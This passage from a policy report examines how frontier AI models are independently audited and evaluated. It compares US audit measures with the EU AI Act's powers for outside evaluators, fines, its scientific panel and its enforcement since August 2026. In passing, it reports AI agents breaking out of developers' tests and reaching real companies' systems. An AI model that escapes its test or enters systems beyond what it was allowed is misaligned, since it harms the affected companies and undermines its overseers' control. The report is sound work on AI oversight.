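| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Developer chooses a licensed IVO; regulations would cover payment | The same, continuously | Under Secretary in full; public redacted | Recommendations; an emergency order if catastrophe is imminent |
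| White House accord | Six signatories | Developer | Not specified | Committee of the developer's board | Not specified |

Under all four measures, the developer chooses the monitor. None of them uses a lottery or a common pool, although those have the best experimental support. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to providing a substitute, with licences, funding rules and a power to order repeat assessments.

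### Supporters, critics and firms that sell audits

Supporters of the accord value its speed, since companies are due to hire auditors a year before Illinois requires it. The agreement also leaves room for legislation, stating that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Mark Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei called the accord a start. The companies might also learn from a voluntary round which kinds of audit are effective before a statute fixes the details.

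Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord does not change that race. A company that pays for a thorough audit and delays a model because of it may lose customers to a rival whose auditor looked less closely. A law that required the same audit of both companies would remove much of that disadvantage.

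The cost of audits is a weak objection to such a law. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AI Assurance Level 2 audit costs $1 million or more, and $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the Illinois threshold. The shortage of qualified people is a stronger objection, because a deadline can push companies to hire whichever firm is available.

Firms that sell audits and advice, such as the one Desai runs, have reason to welcome all these measures. Five weeks after the signing, the accounting firm EY published guidance on the accord by a partner in its risk consulting business (Duggan, 2026, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*). Legislators should expect such firms to favour frequent audits, broad coverage and standards that suit their existing services. The firms' advice may still be sound, and they know more about running audits than most AI researchers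 do.

A firm that helped a company design its controls and then audited them would also have a conflict of interest. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bans most such combinations of work for financial auditors. The accord's four layers do not mention these combinations, and the audit clauses in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act rule them out only if consulting fees count as a financial interest in the developer. A short clause banning firms from auditing their own advice would remove the doubt. Companies choosing auditors in December 2026 could adopt that rule without waiting for a legislature.

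## The European Union's power to appoint outside evaluators

Under all the American measures, the developer chooses its monitor. In the European Union, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can choose the monitor itself, pay it with public money and require the developer to give it access. The Commission acts through its AI Office. Its power comes from the EU's 2024 AI Act and took effect on 2 August 2026.

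### What the Commission can demand

Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer is obeying the law, if the documents it has requested do not settle the question. It can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate systemic risk, meaning a danger serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, such as help with making biological weapons. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in this class. In either case, the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then appoint independent experts to do the evaluation on its behalf.

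Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools", including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, access to the servers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it is running. It can ask for all the access the developer's employees have, and for more if the evaluation needs it. This goes beyond the deepest of the three Access Levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed, and beyond what OpenAI offered in its pilots.

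The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This would stop the developer from collecting the test questions and training its next model on them, but it would also make it harder for the developer to notice that someone has stolen an evaluator's login. The regulation allows the measure only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

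The Commission has much stronger powers to examine models than to investigate the companies that develop them. It can request documents under Article 91, and it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing and safeguards before asking for access. But neither Article 91 nor Article 92 gives it an express right to interview staff or enter premises. After an incident like OpenAI's, an evaluator could examine the responsible model's weights but could not compel the people on call on 27 June to explain why they let the test continue.

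Under Article 93, if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. The Commission can also restrict the sale of a model, or have the developer withdraw or recall it.

### Fines and the developer's rights

Under *Article 101*, a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to give access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, roughly 200 times Illinois's maximum fine for a repeat violation. The same maximum applies to supplying misleading information in reply to a formal request.

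Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty" payments but sets no daily rate. A developer that wanted to keep a secret might therefore treat the fine as a one-time cost. The FRONTIER Act would fine developers by the day, so a longer refusal would cost more.

The Commission must give its reasons for requesting access, specify the technical means, set a deadline and state the possible fine. Before imposing a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file, including other companies' secrets, on condition that they do not share them with their client. If the Commission imposes a fine, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

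A developer can object to an expert but has no veto. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the developer proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the person does not meet the Act's criteria of competence, independence from AI developers and the ability to work objectively. Because the standard of proof is high, a developer cannot quietly reject the assessor most likely to find a fault. OpenAI could do so with Transluce, because it has the right to approve each member of Transluce's team.

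When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert, probably because strict bars could exclude strong candidates such as Apollo, Transluce and METR. The Commission must also consider the expert's earlier evaluations for the Commission itself. This rule addresses the risk that a monitor becomes dependent on a government, but because the field has so few specialists, it could also count against the most experienced ones.

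Neither Article 92 nor the regulation requires the Commission to publish an evaluation, and the experts are bound by professional secrecy. Officials could therefore read a full evaluation without the public knowing it had taken place. By contrast, the public could read METR's reviews of Anthropic, but Anthropic could have ended METR's access.

### The scientific panel

The Act also created a panel of independent scientists that can warn the AI Office about a model. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the panel has 60 members, with at most three from any one country, who serve renewable two-year terms. Most work at universities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the chair, and the members include Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage.

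Under *Article 90*, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class but has not been placed there. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires the votes of at least a simple majority of the members, which means 31 of the 60. An alert does not oblige the Commission to act, but it provides a documented reason to do so and would be awkward to ignore.

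The panel has no test laboratory or right of entry of its own, so its first difficulty would be getting evidence. The European Union's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) partly solves this by letting the panel ask the Commission to request information from a developer. The panel would have to justify that request without having seen the records.

Some panel members also work for organisations that evaluate models. Marius Hobbhahn leads Apollo Research, which has a team inside OpenAI, and Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, which has a contract with the AI Office. The regulation lets the Commission appoint panel members as evaluators without a call for applicants, so a member could vote for an alert and then get the resulting work. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties suggested in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that experts with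 conflicts of interest should be considered only for the Act's advisory forum, where companies and campaign groups already have seats. Following that advice strictly would have kept several people who have tested frontier models off the panel. Members publish declarations of interest, and the Commission could also decline to appoint as an evaluator anyone who voted for the alert in question.

### A tender for €9 million

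The AI Office began buying outside expertise a year before it could compel access. The European Commission's tender notice (2025) appeared on 10 July 2025 and gave bidders until 25 August. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the budget at €9,080,000, divided into six lots. Five of them cover particular dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
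- cyberattacks
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation
- "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from how AI and society affect each other

The sixth lot is for software to test AI agents. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists €2 million for the lot on cyberattacks and €1.8 million each for the lots on CBRN weapons and loss of control, which leaves about €3.5 million for the other three.

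According to the Commission's notice, the contractors will help the AI Office monitor compliance and, in particular, assess risks. For each risk, they will hold workshops with the Office and produce a model of how harm could occur, with scenarios and thresholds. They will also build new tests that will be private to the Commission, so developers would not be able to train on them.

A consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, won the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* lists threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models among the consortium's deliverables. SecureBio (2026) announced its part in the consortium on 3 February 2026, almost seven months after the notice appeared, and named SaferAI and GovAI among the other members.

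SecureBio also evaluates models for Anthropic and has had a contract with CAISI. Its work for Anthropic is a conflict of interest if the Commission asks it to judge a Claude model, although designing a test for every developer's models raises less concern. EU procurement rules let the Commission reject bidders whose other interests could harm their work. The 2026 regulation adds the 12-month look-back and a declaration of interests, but only for experts appointed under Article 92.

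It is unclear whether the contractors count as such experts. The regulation lets the Commission appoint experts in three ways: through a call for applicants, from which it can keep a standing list; by direct appointment from the scientific panel; or through an ordinary procurement procedure. The tender was a procurement procedure, but it closed almost a year before the regulation existed. If the Commission wants FAR.AI's team to test an uncooperative developer's model, it would be safer to appoint the team explicitly under the new rules, so that the developer cannot challenge the appointment.

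### What developers promise in the Code of Practice

The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents, but it does not require developers to hire outside evaluators. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show another way that it meets its obligations.

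Its chapter on safety and security asks developers to have qualified independent evaluators test a model before release, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the independent evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a full assessment. The developer must know the earlier model well enough to compare the two, and the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks. The second is when the developer searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and still found no suitable evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

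Both exceptions let the developer judge first whether it qualifies. The comparison with an earlier model is reasonable for a small update, but it relies heavily on benchmarks, and two models with equal scores can behave differently over a long task. The exception for a failed search is hard to avoid because specialists are so scarce. Developers could exploit it by offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept, so the AI Office should ask to see the offer as well as the result of the search.

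After release, developers are to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions, including the chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators. They also promise not to train on the evaluators' tests without permission and not to take legal action against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as leaving users' private data alone. Developers can normally delay publication of the findings by at most 30 working days. They need not offer this access for a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

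These are better terms than most evaluators had in 2025, but the developer still picks the evaluator and usually pays it for work done before release. This makes the Code closer to Illinois's audit than to Article 92, which lets the AI Office appoint its own experts. Those experts can check the work of evaluators the developer chose, just as independent agencies re-measured pollution in Gujarat.

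Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the duties on outside evaluation. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that most of the relevant developers have now signed. When setting a fine, the Commission must take into account a developer's commitments under the Code.

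### Enforcement since August 2026

The 2026 AI Omnibus postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but did not change the AI Office's new powers over general-purpose models or their starting date, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, is therefore not yet covered, while GPT-5, which OpenAI released five days after the cut-off, already is.

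The AI Office describes private "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its "first tool of choice", and intends to use formal powers where they are not enough. Talks are quick and take few resources, and a developer may admit more in a meeting than in a letter its lawyers have edited. But because the talks are private, outsiders cannot tell whether the Office is pressing developers hard or has come to share their views.

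The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

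In October, Virkkunen said the Commission was asking developers about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. By then the Commission was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. If the replies also fall short, the Commission will have met the main condition for a compliance evaluation under Article 92. All the measures reported so far are requests for information, and it is unclear whether the Commission has used Article 92.

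The investigation has raised a dispute about the Act's scope. Some lawyers argue that the break-ins happened during testing and so fall under the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption fits OpenAI's prototype well, since OpenAI never meant to release it. The Commission can respond that developers must notify it when they know they are *developing* one of the most advanced models, so at least some duties begin before release. The Act also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, and the agents did reach real companies. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not describe an escape well.

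The Commission's argument looks stronger for a test version of a model that the developer later sold in Europe than for a prototype that stayed in the laboratory. More cases may follow. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). If the lawyers are right, Article 92 would not cover many of the internal models that governments know least about.

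The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 through negotiation. It could test the model by September, three months after Anthropic had released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the negotiations took five months and that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The talks began before the Commission had its new powers. They show how long a public body can wait when it has to ask for access, but not whether a legal order would have been faster.

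### One case from alert to finding

Suppose an American developer sells a model in Europe and reports that it gives little help with growing dangerous viruses. In early 2027, members of the scientific panel see results from outside tests that suggest otherwise. The table shows how the case would move through the procedure. The times are illustrative, except that the law guarantees the developer at least three weeks to reply at the end.

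| Step | What happens | Weeks | Reported use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | At least 31 panel members vote for a reasoned alert | 2 | None |
| Information | The AI Office informs the Board and asks the developer for its test records | 4 | Formal requests since 24 August |
| Decision | The Office consults the Board; the Commission orders access and sets a deadline | 2 | None |
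| Experts | The Commission appoints two biologists from the panel; the developer may object | 2 | None |
| Testing | The experts test a version without safeguards and examine the model's inner workings | 4 | None under Article 92; ENISA's access came from negotiation |
| Finding | The Commission sends preliminary findings and the developer replies | 3 | None |

The case takes 17 weeks, and most of its steps have no public precedent. The total would be 45 weeks if the Commission had to find the experts through a new tender that took 30 weeks, the time between the 2025 notice and SecureBio's announcement. The developer might have replaced the model by then.

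The Commission can also move faster by investigating a systemic risk without waiting for an alert or documents, which would cut the case to 11 weeks. In an emergency, it can order interim measures before opening formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act. Such measures would help with a dangerous product but might come too late for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which was over in days.

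The developer could obstruct the case most during testing, for example by supplying a slow connection or a version of the model that differs from the one on sale. The regulation forbids constraints that materially impede the evaluation and lets the Commission set minimum speeds. The finding would also have the same limits as any other test. The experts could report how much the model helped on their tasks, but a judge reviewing a fine might want to know whether that help was dangerous enough to count as a breach.

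### A public client with few staff

The European design removes the strongest pressure on a monitor, because a developer that dislikes an expert's findings cannot withhold the expert's fee or block the Commission's next invitation. An expert may still hope to work for the developer later, and the regulation covers past contracts but sets no waiting period before future ones. A one-year waiting period would help, though some specialists would refuse the work because of it.

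The shortage of money and staff is a larger problem. At AVERI's cost of about $460,000 per employee, the whole €9 million tender would pay for a little over 20 person-years, spread over six subjects. A pooled levy on developers could raise more money without giving any of them a say in who is hired, but the Act does not create one.

The AI Office had 36 people in its evaluation unit in July (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Virkkunen counted more than 40 people in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The European Commission (2026) expects about 40 further openings for contract staff in 2027, including lawyers, paralegals and technologists. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism within the EU of the pace and resources of enforcement.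 By late November, civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

The Commission could avoid much of the delay at little expense by filling its standing list of experts now, vetting them for conflicts of interest and security in advance, and running one routine evaluation of a cooperative developer's model. The evaluation would expose practical problems, such as how to deliver weights or switch off logging safely, before an urgent case arose.

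Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the Commission's power over them depends on their wish to sell in Europe. That power is strong over a company with many European customers, because the Commission can fine it a share of its worldwide turnover and take its model off the market. But a developer can release a model in Europe late or not at all, and the Commission would then have little basis for testing it. According to Uuk, the EU supports a Finnish and Norwegian plan, which 20 more countries have signed, to create an international monitor of AI safety. Virkkunen acknowledged in the autumn that Washington opposes international regulation, and without American cooperation the monitor would have no right to see most of the models it was meant to watch.
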